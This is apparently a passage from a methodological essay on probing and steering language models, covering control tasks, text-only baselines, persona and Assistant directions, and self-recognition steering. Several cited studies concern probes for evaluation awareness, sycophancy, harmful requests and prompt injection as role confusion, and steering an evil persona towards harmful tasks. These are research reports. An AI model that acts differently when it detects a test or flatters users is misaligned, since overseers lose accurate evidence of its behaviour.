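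Low selectivity is hard to interpret, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the best model for a control task simply memorises each word's label. "Love" always has the same label in the control task, whereas a real tagger has to work out whether it is a noun or a verb in each sentence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), there were other reasons to think the method was selective, but it still scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. The paper attributes the problem to the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The activations contain the identity of each word, so they supply much of what the control task needs.

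Hewitt and Liang's method doesn't apply directly to frames. A probe for the speaker usually reads one fixed place in each text, such as the last token. That word may be the same in every text, in which case a label tied to it would never vary. Researchers usually shuffle the real labels among the texts instead.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran this check on probes for beliefs. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor may or may not see. A statement about Noor's belief follows, and the probe has to tell from the last token whether it is correct. Accuracy reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, an older model trained on far less text. With shuffled labels, every probe scored at chance. They consider the Llama probes selective but say Pythia's accuracy was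 too low to tell.

They also take the result as evidence against spurious correlations, which claims too much. Once a researcher shuffles the labels, nothing in an unseen text predicts its label, so no probe can do better than guessing. The control would reveal that a probe had been tested on its own training texts, but not that it relies on wording, because shuffling breaks the link between wording and label along with every other link. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This doesn't follow for frames, because a probe that only detects "once upon a time" would also be highly selective.

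*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) has the figures to show the difference. Its probes identify which of ten emotions a description expresses:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on word embeddings, before any context | 54.5% |
| Word counts, no language model | 54.6% |
| Best probe, at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The shuffled labels make the best probe look 53 points better than nothing, but counting words accounts for about 44 of those points.

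A better use of arbitrary labels is to shuffle them only among items that share a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run, and activations from early in the reasoning work more often. The control therefore shuffles labels among activations from the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can learn only that early activations tend to work, so any improvement by the real probe must come from something other than position. The real probe's AUC was higher by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another. A probe for fictional level needs the same check, because an inner story tends to be in the middle of a text. One could also shuffle speaker labels among texts in which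 the same name is nearest to "I".

Passing any of these controls also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) trained belief probes on four models that take images as well as text. The probes scored between 78% and 94%, compared with chance for random labels. Pushing the activations along the belief direction changed the models' answers about what an agent had seen, but hardly affected those about what the agent should do next.

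### Classifiers that see only the text

The most direct way to measure how well words alone predict the labels is to train a second classifier on the same texts and labels, without the activations. This is usually a logistic regression on word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more (TF-IDF). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms both this classifier and always guessing the most common label.

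How much a probe outperforms a classifier based only on word counts varies from slightly to substantially. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect replies that tell users what they want to hear. Word-count classifiers came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe on Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-count classifier on the same synthetic conversations as its probe, and the classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets.

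A probe's margin over a text-only classifier also depends on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests. In one set of prompts, harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On that set, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

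Activations can't add information to the text, so such a margin shows only that the model has put some of that information into a form that a weighted sum of activations can pick out and a weighted sum of word counts can't. How impressive that is depends on the baseline. If half the texts contain *Ben said to Ana* and the other half *Ana said to Ben*, counts of single words are the same in both halves, so a baseline that uses them scores 50%, and any probe that can identify the speaker beats it easily. But a baseline that also counts pairs of neighbouring words scores 100%, because "Ben said" appears only in the first half and "Ana said" only in the second.

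A much stronger baseline uses a text encoder, a separate neural network that turns a whole passage into one vector. A linear classifier on that vector can use word order, topic and tone. This baseline may be too strong, because a good encoder may itself represent who is speaking. If the probe and the baseline do equally well, both could be relying on surface cues, or the language model and the encoder could both represent the speaker.

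### The same words in different frames

A researcher can also keep the words fixed instead of measuring how much they reveal about the label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this for five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and the output of a tool. They placed each of a set of non-conversational web passages inside all five kinds of role tag. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the role from a single token's activation. Topic, vocabulary and length were the same for all five roles, so the probe couldn't use them to tell the roles apart.

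Only the tags still differed. Attention can carry the identity of a tag forward to every later token, so a probe could succeed by detecting that trace without the model representing who is speaking. Keeping the text constant during training also doesn't limit what the probe responds to later. When Ye and colleagues applied their probes to text whose style and tags conflicted, the readings followed the style more than the tags.

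*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) holds the text less constant. It built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a request for help and the other as a test. The paper considers it unlikely that the probe captures unrelated features. But the prompts in a pair differ in some words, such as references to a benchmark, and with only 16 pairs, a few such words could determine the probe's direction. Noël found that changing the wording around the task can turn directions of this kind a long way.

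To test for fictional level, one could put *The sky is green, and the harbour is quiet* after "In the novel," in one version and after "In this city," in the other, and read the activation at "quiet". The marker has to come first because an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. For the same reason, a probe that reads a token before the marker should score at chance. If it doesn't, something else in the texts reveals which version is which.

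### Unfamiliar markers and crossed items

A probe that has only learned to detect "In the novel," should fail on text that uses "On stage," instead. To test this, a researcher keeps some markers out of the training data and tests the probe on them. For speakers, she might train on tags such as "said Ben" and test on play scripts, where a name and a colon come before each line. Tsatsos did something similar with harmful requests, sorting the prompts into eight groups by their type of alarming wording and always testing a probe on a group it had not seen. A probe that succeeds on unfamiliar markers doesn't depend on any one phrase, but it may still rely on cues that all the markers share. For example, a line in a play and a quotation in a novel both tend to sound like speech.

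Crossed items control for shared cues by making the cue and the frame disagree. Devbunova (2026) used them in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to check probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with everyday requests, so a prompt's purpose and format always change together. Devbunova matched the lengths, trained a probe on this contrast, and then rewrote everyday requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as a rough stand-in for tests in a casual format.

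| Prompts | Labelled "test" after usual training | Labelled "test" after training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in a casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classifies almost every item correctly on the contrast it learned but gets almost every crossed item wrong, because it had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. It was not detecting register, since it still classed the requests as everyday ones when they were put into formal academic prose without the template.

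The second probe is more encouraging, but I would not yet conclude that it detects tests.

Both sets of everyday requests came from one collection of chat logs, and none of the test items did, so the probe could be distinguishing that collection from other text. Rewriting can also introduce new cues. Some of Devbunova's rewritten requests came back with answers filled in, and before she removed these, the first probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

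### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for fictional level. She collects accounts of real events (level 0), mostly in a plain style, and stories (level 1), mostly in the style of fairy tales. The figures here are invented. Her probe gets 94% of unseen texts right, and 50% with shuffled labels. A word-count classifier gets 91%. She then writes crossed items, which tell real events like fairy tales and stories like news reports.

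| Invented accuracy | Ordinary items | Crossed items |
|---|---|---|
| Level probe | 94% | 52% |
| Word counts | 91% | 11% |

She learned almost nothing from the shuffled labels, and the 3-point margin over word counts gave her reason to doubt the probe. She can't use it to measure level, because it fails on the crossed items, where style and level don't match.

The probe may still read the level as well as the style. Suppose its output is the sum of a contribution ℓ from the level and a contribution s from the style. On ordinary items both favour the right answer, so the total is ℓ + s. On crossed items the style favours the wrong answer, so the total is ℓ − s. If ℓ were zero, the probe would be wrong on crossed items about as often as it was right on ordinary ones, and its accuracy would be about 6%. Devbunova's first probe behaved like this. An accuracy near 50% suggests instead that ℓ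 and s are about equal and cancel out.

She should also score the two kinds of crossed item separately, because a probe that labels every unfamiliar text a story would also score 50% overall, by getting all the stories right and all the real events wrong. If the probe scores near 50% on both kinds, she should next train a new probe on all four combinations and test it on new subjects and new markers. A high score would mean that the activations contain information about the level, and that the first probe mixed level with style because its training data didn't separate them.

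### A preference probe that follows the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, compared a probe that ought to change with the persona against a text-encoder baseline. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model picks it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activation at the end of the user's turn. On unseen tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A linear probe on a text encoder, trained on the same utilities, did worse for both models, and the gap widened on topics left out of training.

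The main test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers wrote a compliant reply into the assistant's turn and read the probe at the end of it. They did this once with the default Assistant and once after a prompt that describes Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The figures are for Gemma and give the average score of the harmful version minus that of the harmless one:

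| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe was trained only on the Assistant's choices, yet under the evil persona it scores the harmful tasks higher. If it read only the tasks, its scores would not change, because the tasks are the same in both columns. The encoder received the same conversation, including the persona prompt, and still scored the harmless tasks higher. A control persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, weakened the preference for harmless tasks without reversing it, so adding a persona prompt is not enough to cause the reversal.

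The probe and the encoder differ less than the signs of their scores suggest. The encoder's score also moved towards the harmful tasks, but it didn't cross zero. On a different test, which compared true and false statements, the encoder's preference did reverse under prompts that told the model to lie, so a reversal can occur without a chat model's activations. The probe's reversal on harmful tasks also occurred only on Gemma at the end of the assistant's turn. At the end of the user's turn, and on Qwen at either point, the difference shrank towards zero without crossing it. At the end of the user's turn, the encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the probe did.

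Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. The evil prompt lists the kinds of harm its character wants to help with, so a match between that list and the task might contribute to the result. A tighter experiment changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for instance from being fascinated by a subject to finding it dull. The probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions of the sentence name the subject, so topic matching alone can't explain this. The model could still be looking up the words "fascinated" and "dull" when it reaches the task.

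The probe also predicted the choices of other personas. The evil persona's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should do worse than guessing. The probe's predictions had a weak but positive correlation with the evil persona's utilities, at +0.243. For every pair among seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. But the predictions also reflected the training persona's preferences, correlating with them at about 0.67 even after the researchers controlled for the preferences of the persona being tested.

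### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether Gemma's choices depend on this direction by adding it to the activations on one task's words and subtracting it from those on the other's. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they steered most strongly against it, and about 99% of the time when they steered most strongly towards it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the two extremes are exploratory, but the size of the effect leaves little doubt that it is real.

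The same direction worked under six persona prompts, moving the average from about 5% to about 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This is evidence against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since following the prompt more closely should have pushed the evil persona towards harm whichever task the researchers favoured.

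These results don't extend to every model or every kind of persona. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen. When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's choices no better than guessing (r = −0.10), and the sadist's probe did little better on the Assistant's choices (r = 0.05). On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe did transfer to personas that other researchers had trained into the weights. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate.

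### Why this is not a variable for the speaker

The probe's direction represents something like "the current persona favours this task". Its value depends on who the persona is but doesn't identify the persona. If Ana and Ben both love maths, the probe should give a maths problem the same high score whichever of them is speaking. If Ben loves maths and hates cooking, the score should fall when he moves from maths to cooking, although the speaker hasn't changed. A variable for the speaker would instead differ between Ana and Ben even where their tastes agree, and would stay the same when Ben changed tasks.

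The model has to combine the persona with the task somewhere to compute the preference. It might store a representation of the persona and use it for each task, or it might reread the words of the persona prompt every time, as in the cue-reading hypothesis. We would expect the sign flip in either case.

Steering doesn't distinguish between them, because it changes the preference after the model has computed it. In the two-cities example, the equivalent would be finding the direction for "Oslo" and pushing the model to answer "Lima" instead. The push would change the answer whether or not the model had ever represented Ben as the speaker.

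## Steering a model from one speaker to another

To test whether a model uses information about the speaker, an experimenter has to find a direction that represents the speaker, rather than one of the speaker's preferences, and steer the model along it.

### Making a direction and adding it

The usual recipe is the difference of means that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions. The experimenter takes it between two speakers at a layer ℓ:

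v(ℓ) = (mean activation when Ben speaks) − (mean activation when Ana speaks)

While the model processes a new text, she adds this vector to the activation at each token i that she has chosen:

h(i, ℓ) ← h(i, ℓ) + α v(ℓ)

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards Ben and a negative one pushes it towards Ana. At α = 1, steering moves the average activation for Ana exactly onto the average for Ben, so much larger values can put the model in states that ordinary text never produces. Many papers rescale v first, so a strength of 2 in one paper can't be compared with a strength of 2 in another.

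The vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If Ben lives in Oslo in all of them, part of the vector will represent Oslo. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) addresses a similar problem by computing a direction for how authoritative a claim sounds from matched prompts with the same correct answer. For speakers, the experimenter could vary where Ana and Ben live across the texts, using each city equally often for both. If Ben lives in Oslo in the test text, the vector can't supply that fact, so the model has to get it from the text.

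It's hard to tell in advance which directions will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the distance between the two averages for 50 behaviours and found that the distance did not predict how well steering changed the behaviour.

### What should change along with the speaker

Suppose the text about Ana in Lima and Ben in Oslo also states that only Ben has read a certain letter. Ana says, "I am going home now." The experimenter adds the vector for Ben and asks the model four questions. The table shows the expected answers without steering and under three hypotheses about what the vector does.

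| Question | No steering | Adds Ben's tone | Favours the word "Oslo" | Makes Ben the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is "I"? | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| Where is the speaker going? | Lima | Lima | Oslo | Oslo |
| Does the speaker know what the letter says? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Where does Ana live? | Lima | Lima | Oslo | Lima |

A model that only starts to write like Ben may seem to a reader to have changed speaker, but its answers would stay the same. The question about Ana's home matters because its answer should not change when the speaker does.

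Steering can also appear to work because it favors an answer's label rather than its content. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had the expected effect in all 12 groups of tests with the original answer labels, but in only 6 to 8 of them after the researchers reversed the labels. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) similarly reports that unsteered models followed a new assignment of labels, while part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. An experimenter who offers "A) Ana, B) Ben" should therefore also offer "A) Ben, B) Ana".

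### Strength, controls and a probe's own reading

A single steering strength shows little, so the experimenter should try a range of values of α and plot the answers against them, which gives a *dose-response* curve. If the vector represents the speaker, "Oslo" should become more likely as α rises and less likely as it falls below zero, well before the text becomes incoherent. A curve from one context may not hold in another. For example, steering along one direction had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras, and on open-ended prompts the preference direction of Gilg and colleagues appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

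A *specificity control* repeats the experiment with an equally large but unrelated vector, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed the same way as the real ones but from shuffled labels, and vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. All three had average effects near zero, while the real vectors had an effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale.

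A steering test can be too easy to pass if its only controls are random vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* steered models with vectors that prompt them to perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544 and a random one only 0.175, but three structured comparison vectors scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. If the random vector had been the only comparison, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the right vector. Similarly, a vector that steers from Ana to Ben should be compared with one that steers from Carla to Diego.

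When steering has no effect, the experimenter needs a *positive control*. She uses the same set-up to test another vector that should change the same answers. If that vector has no effect either, she has learned nothing about the speaker. Independent attempts to steer models along a direction for a text's role in a conversation, such as user or tool, have had conflicting results, and one of them, by Mogford, failed its positive control.

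Some experimenters report that steering moved a probe's reading. When they steer along the probe's own direction, this has to happen. For a probe that reads w · h + b, steering gives

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α (w · v)

If v is w itself, adding αv to h raises the probe's reading by α‖w‖², even if h is a list of random numbers. The higher reading therefore doesn't show that the model uses the change. Reading the probe a few layers later helps less than one might expect, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of the added vector remains. Evidence that steering changed the speaker has to come from what the model writes.

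### Away from the Assistant

The best-known direction of this kind separates a chat model's default persona from all the others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they expressed the role. The team averaged the activations over the reply tokens for each role and then computed

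Assistant Axis = (mean for the default Assistant) − (mean over all fully played roles)

The test of the axis used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, which the models usually play while describing themselves as AI. Each model answered questions such as "What is your name?" while being steered away from the Assistant at every token. Steering made all three models reply as some other persona more often. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gives its name as Qwen and its maker as Tongyi Lab. With steering, it gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as a software developer with over ten years' experience. In the economist role, also with steering, it gave its birthplace as São Paulo.

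The name, origin and past in these replies change along with the tone, so a change of tone alone doesn't explain them. The replies nearly meet the requirement in the first row of the table. However, Qwen made up Alex Carter's life as it replied, so there are no earlier facts about him to check the replies against. An experimenter can't tell whether Qwen retrieved what the new speaker knows or wrote whatever suits a human developer.

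The axis also doesn't select a particular speaker. Steering away from the Assistant tends to produce humans in Qwen, nonhuman characters in Gemma and an even mix in Llama. At extreme steering strengths, Gemma and Llama produce mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gives far more harmful answers, so distance along the axis can't separate Ana from Ben.

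Part of what the axis represents may exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which have had no assistant training, along the axis and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. It seems that the axis already represents a type of helpful professional in base models, and that later training adds being an AI. During a conversation, a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message. Requests for checklists keep it near the Assistant end, and questions about what the model feels move it away.

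*Social Priors* (2026) later tested the axis on a decision instead of a self-description. It steered Qwen3-32B with the axis and with directions for particular roles and traits, at three layers, while the model chose how much money to send. The axis changed the amount by at most $0.42, and no persona direction changed it by more than $0.24, compared with a natural gap of $1.66 between a prosocial and an antisocial version of the model. I would not count this as a failed replication, since Alex Carter need not be more or less generous than Qwen. It does suggest that a vector strong enough to change how a model introduces itself may leave much of its behavior unchanged.

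### Bringing the Assistant back into a persona

*Many Are My Names*, by Adelaide Danilov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, looks for smaller components of the difference between speakers. The team studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, in three settings. In the Assistant setting, it answered 7,500 everyday messages that expressed 25 different emotions, aimed at the model, the user or someone else. In the roleplay setting, it answered 30,000 such messages as one of four personas: Jamy, a janitor in a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. In the story setting, it wrote 5,000 stories on request. Each of the 42,500 samples contains 50 tokens of the model's reply.

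Danilov and colleagues split the activations at layers 9, 17 and 22 into sparse autoencoder features. They looked at five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rarely active or about equally active everywhere. To filter out features that depended on surface cues, they then tested the features between the turns on varied prompts. They replaced "You are Jamy" with "You're Jamy" or "Respond as Jamy", and the original story instruction with "Tell a story". As a harder test, they gave the model the opening of a story to continue, without an instruction to tell a story. A feature passed if it stayed active in at least 40% of the samples under every variation.

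The story continuation test excluded the most features. Many story features still appeared under the new instruction but disappeared when the model merely continued a story. These features, which the team set aside as a separate group, made up about 60% of all the features found only in stories at each of the three layers. Most of the features that seemed to mark a story therefore marked the moment when the model starts one on request.

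The team then steered the model with each feature on 12 fixed prompts, adding or subtracting the feature's direction at twice its peak activation. This produced 72 replies per feature, in six groups of 12, one for each combination of setting and direction of steering. Another model, Qwen-3.7 Max, described the effect and marked the replies that showed it. The team kept a feature if at least 10 of the 12 replies showed the effect in two or more groups. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

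Fifteen of these make other speakers more like the Assistant. Four, all at layer 9, replace the character with an Assistant that talks about the task. To test whether these four work only by garbling the instruction to play a persona, the team let the persona reply before they began steering. Three of the four still brought the Assistant back, provided the steering covered part of a later user turn.

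One of the test prompts tells the model that it is Lyra, an elven archivist, and asks who it is. Normally the model replies in character, as "I". With feature 17452 added, the reply began, "Okay, let's start with the assumption that you are Lyra", then discussed Lyra's expertise in the third person. The pronouns for Lyra changed from "I" to "you" and "she", as would be expected if someone else were now speaking.

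But the feature is not a marker for the Assistant, because it is inactive when the Assistant answers as itself. Of the three settings, it is active only in stories, including at the start of every one requested. It may represent working out how to carry out a task, which a chat model usually does in the Assistant's voice.

Other features change the speaker's manner but not its identity. Adding feature 972 makes Lyra keep asking whether the user has any questions, but she remains Lyra. Features for such Assistant traits are often active in the four personas too. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings is active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. In stories, the trait features are almost never active. Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of the Assistant that story characters lack.

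The activity figures are weak support for this, because the Assistant and the personas answered largely the same emotional messages, while a person who asks for a story hasn't said anything that needs comforting. The steering results are better evidence, because the characters did not take on the traits when the team added the trait features from layers 9 and 17 as the model wrote a story.

### A feature that follows the request

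Two features at layer 9 seemed to separate immersed writing, in which the model writes as a character, from detached writing, in which the Assistant describes or performs a character. The team calls the immersed state *Immersive Simulation Mode*. The table shows how often each feature was active at least once in a sample.

| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
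| Jamy, the janitor | 100% | 100% |
| Jane, the teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Poppy, the dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Story continued from an opening | 20.5% | 100% |

Feature 4360 tracks requests for fiction more closely than fiction itself. It is active in every requested story and nearly every roleplay, and seldom otherwise. As the last row shows, it is active only about a fifth of the time in continued stories, which are just as fictional as requested ones. A probe for fictional level, trained on requested stories and ordinary chats, could score very well by relying on this feature.

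Feature 133 passes that test but fails others. Jane is as much a persona as Jamy, yet the feature is active in fewer than half of her samples, perhaps because she talks much like the Assistant. It was also active without any fiction, in 23% of Assistant samples in which the user was stressed about something in their own life or expressed stress towards the model or someone else. The feature seems to track a vivid, theatrical way of writing. Neither feature identifies a text's level of fiction, and the dataset has no stories inside stories.

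The steering results support this reading. When the team subtracted feature 133, the elven archivist answered, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." The reply dropped the spectacles, the velvet robe and the smell of parchment from the unsteered version, but kept the name, the job and the library. In terms of the four questions about Ana and Ben, only the tone changed. Adding the feature had a larger effect in the printed example, where a narrator describes what "her" fingers touch and Lyra no longer speaks for herself. When the team added feature 4360 to a conversation with the Assistant, it still introduced itself as Gemma, made by Google DeepMind.

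The team also measured how far such features push the model along an axis from the Assistant to the personas. A feature that points partly along this axis would move the reading by arithmetic alone, so they used 40 random features to estimate how much movement to expect at each angle to the axis, and subtracted it. Features like 133 still moved the activations by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations more than random ones at the layer where the effect was largest. The corrected shift is more informative than the raw reading, but it still measures activations rather than behaviour.

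### How much 12 prompts can show

Each setting had only four test prompts, so a feature that changes Lyra in one way might change Ana in another. The main tests also used only one steering strength, and it was high, at twice the feature's highest activation anywhere in the data. The team says they analysed the direction and consistency of the effects, not how these depend on strength. Weaker steering might change the style without changing the speaker.

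As a specificity control, they steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of these met the same requirement for consistent effects as the real features. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the kind of effect is more informative. At layer 9, a quarter of the real features made the writing more literary, and none of the 36 random directions did. No random direction at any layer brought out the Assistant, but this is weaker evidence, because only three or four cases would be expected even if random directions did so as often as the real features.

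Two people checked a sample of 191 replies. The judge model's verdicts matched the first person's about 92% of the time on whether a reply showed the effect the judge had described. The two people did not check whether "brings back the Assistant" describes the effect better than, say, "stops to plan the answer".

Danilov and colleagues repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sparse autoencoders trained by another group. The clearest immersion feature in Llama was active in none of the Assistant samples, at least 99.8% of the roleplay and requested-story samples, and 85.8% of continued stories. Its activation depends far less on the request than that of feature 4360. When the team subtracted the feature, Lyra remained Lyra but called herself an expert in information management. These results make it unlikely that the findings are specific to one model or one set of features. Because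 the team reused the messages, personas and judging method, the results don't show whether the findings hold for other material.

### Claiming to have written a text

Researchers have also steered a model's answer to whether it wrote a given text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) took 290 pairs of texts, each with one text by the model and one by a human, for which the model had correctly identified both authors. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for the model's own texts. To keep the resulting vector from simply favouring certain answers, they removed its components along the directions for words such as "A", "Yes", "I" and "He".

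At layers 14 to 16 and moderate strengths, adding the vector made the model claim to have written essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. The effect weakened at higher strengths. At layer 16 and strength 10, the model claimed about 80% of the texts it hadn't written, compared with about 35% unsteered and 100% at the best settings. On an unrelated task about recognising people's names, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, but subtracting a large multiple of it had a modest effect.

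Ackerman and Panickssery used some single prompts to test whether the vector represents the idea of oneself or only makes first-person words more likely. Given a choice between "I am not the author" and "The author is myself", the vector made the model choose the second, which doesn't start with "I". It also made the model say that it was Optimus, a humanoid robot made by Tesla. But the vector also had some effect on the words themselves. When the researchers subtracted enough of it, the model chose "Mn" over "Me" as the abbreviation for Maine.

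In their most telling experiment, they added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer, and this changed the model's answer about who had written the text. It also worked when the model had to pick which of two texts it had written and answer "1" or "2", so a preference for saying "me" can't explain the effect. It is less certain what the vector adds to the text. The passages that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector may make a text seem like a chatbot's, leading the model to infer that the text is its own.

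*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up, shows that a strong steering effect doesn't establish what a direction represents. G. steered the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along a direction for entropy, meaning how uncertain the model is about the next token. The test used 20 summaries by the model and 20 by humans. Without steering, the model gave a probability of 0.85 that it had written its own summaries and 0.16 that it had written the human ones. Steering along the entropy direction, which has no evident connection to the self, raised both figures to about 0.99 at one extreme and lowered them to about 0.05 at the other.

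The effect also depended on which tokens were steered. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised the probability for human texts from 0.16 to 0.71. When G. steered only the summary, the model labeled its own texts as not its own in both steering directions, unlike in the earlier experiment. The two studies used different models and vectors, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they don't suggest one simple mechanism either.

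G. also asked the question of a model playing various personas, and "me" referred to whichever persona the model was playing. On average, a persona claimed its own summaries with probability 0.78, and the other personas were less likely to claim them. This question would be a good test of steering between speakers. If the model is steered from the Assistant towards a pirate, it should claim the pirate's texts and deny writing the Assistant's.

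### The same words in another speaker's turn

In these authorship experiments, texts by different authors also differ in style. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by placing the same neutral text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message, then asking the model who had written it. Of 25 models, 13 represented the assistant's version as distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also reliably identify their own messages, but none of the other 12 could.

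The team worked out, at each layer, the eight directions along which the assistant's version differed most from the user's. They didn't add a fixed vector. For an activation x, they replaced its position along those directions with that of y, the activation at the same token when the text stands in the other turn:

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

B contains the eight directions, so the edit changes only the components along them. The size of the change is adjusted for each token, which avoids steering too strongly.

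Across six models, one of them tested in two modes, giving the assistant's message the user's values made the models stop attributing it to themselves, and the probability of the answer "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models attribute a user's message to themselves, with effects ranging from slight to complete. Edits along random directions changed the probability by at most 0.15, nearly as much as the smallest effect of the real edit, 0.17. The models still answered correctly at least 93% of the time when asked about the last number in the message or an unrelated multiplication.

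Li and colleagues also tested the edit in a game in which the model is never asked who wrote anything. The writer of one message says they have chosen a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message is in the assistant's turn, since the model then chose the number, and should guess if it is in the user's turn. Without edits, the game worked in nine combinations of model, mode and instructions. In all nine, at least one of the two edits changed the model's role as predicted, and neither changed it in the opposite direction. Random directions changed the share of games in which the model took a given role by at most 0.02.

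Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a real change of speaker. The announcement applies to whoever wrote it, much as "I" refers to whoever says it. The edit changes what the announcement implies for the model's next move but leaves the contents of the message intact. The experiment covers only two speakers, the model and its user, both outside any story.

The edited state may also depend on a surface cue. The chat format of Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. When the team left out the block and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability that it claimed its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning switched on, the model still claimed 63% of its own messages.

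## Swapping activations between speakers and between levels of fiction

In their experiment on messages in different turns, Li and colleagues copied part of an activation from one version of a conversation into another. *Activation patching* usually copies whole activations, often between two quite different texts. Unlike a steering vector, which is an average over many texts, a patch is a state that the model computed on one particular text. The experimenter can choose the two texts so that each explanation of the model's behaviour predicts a different answer.

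### How a patch works

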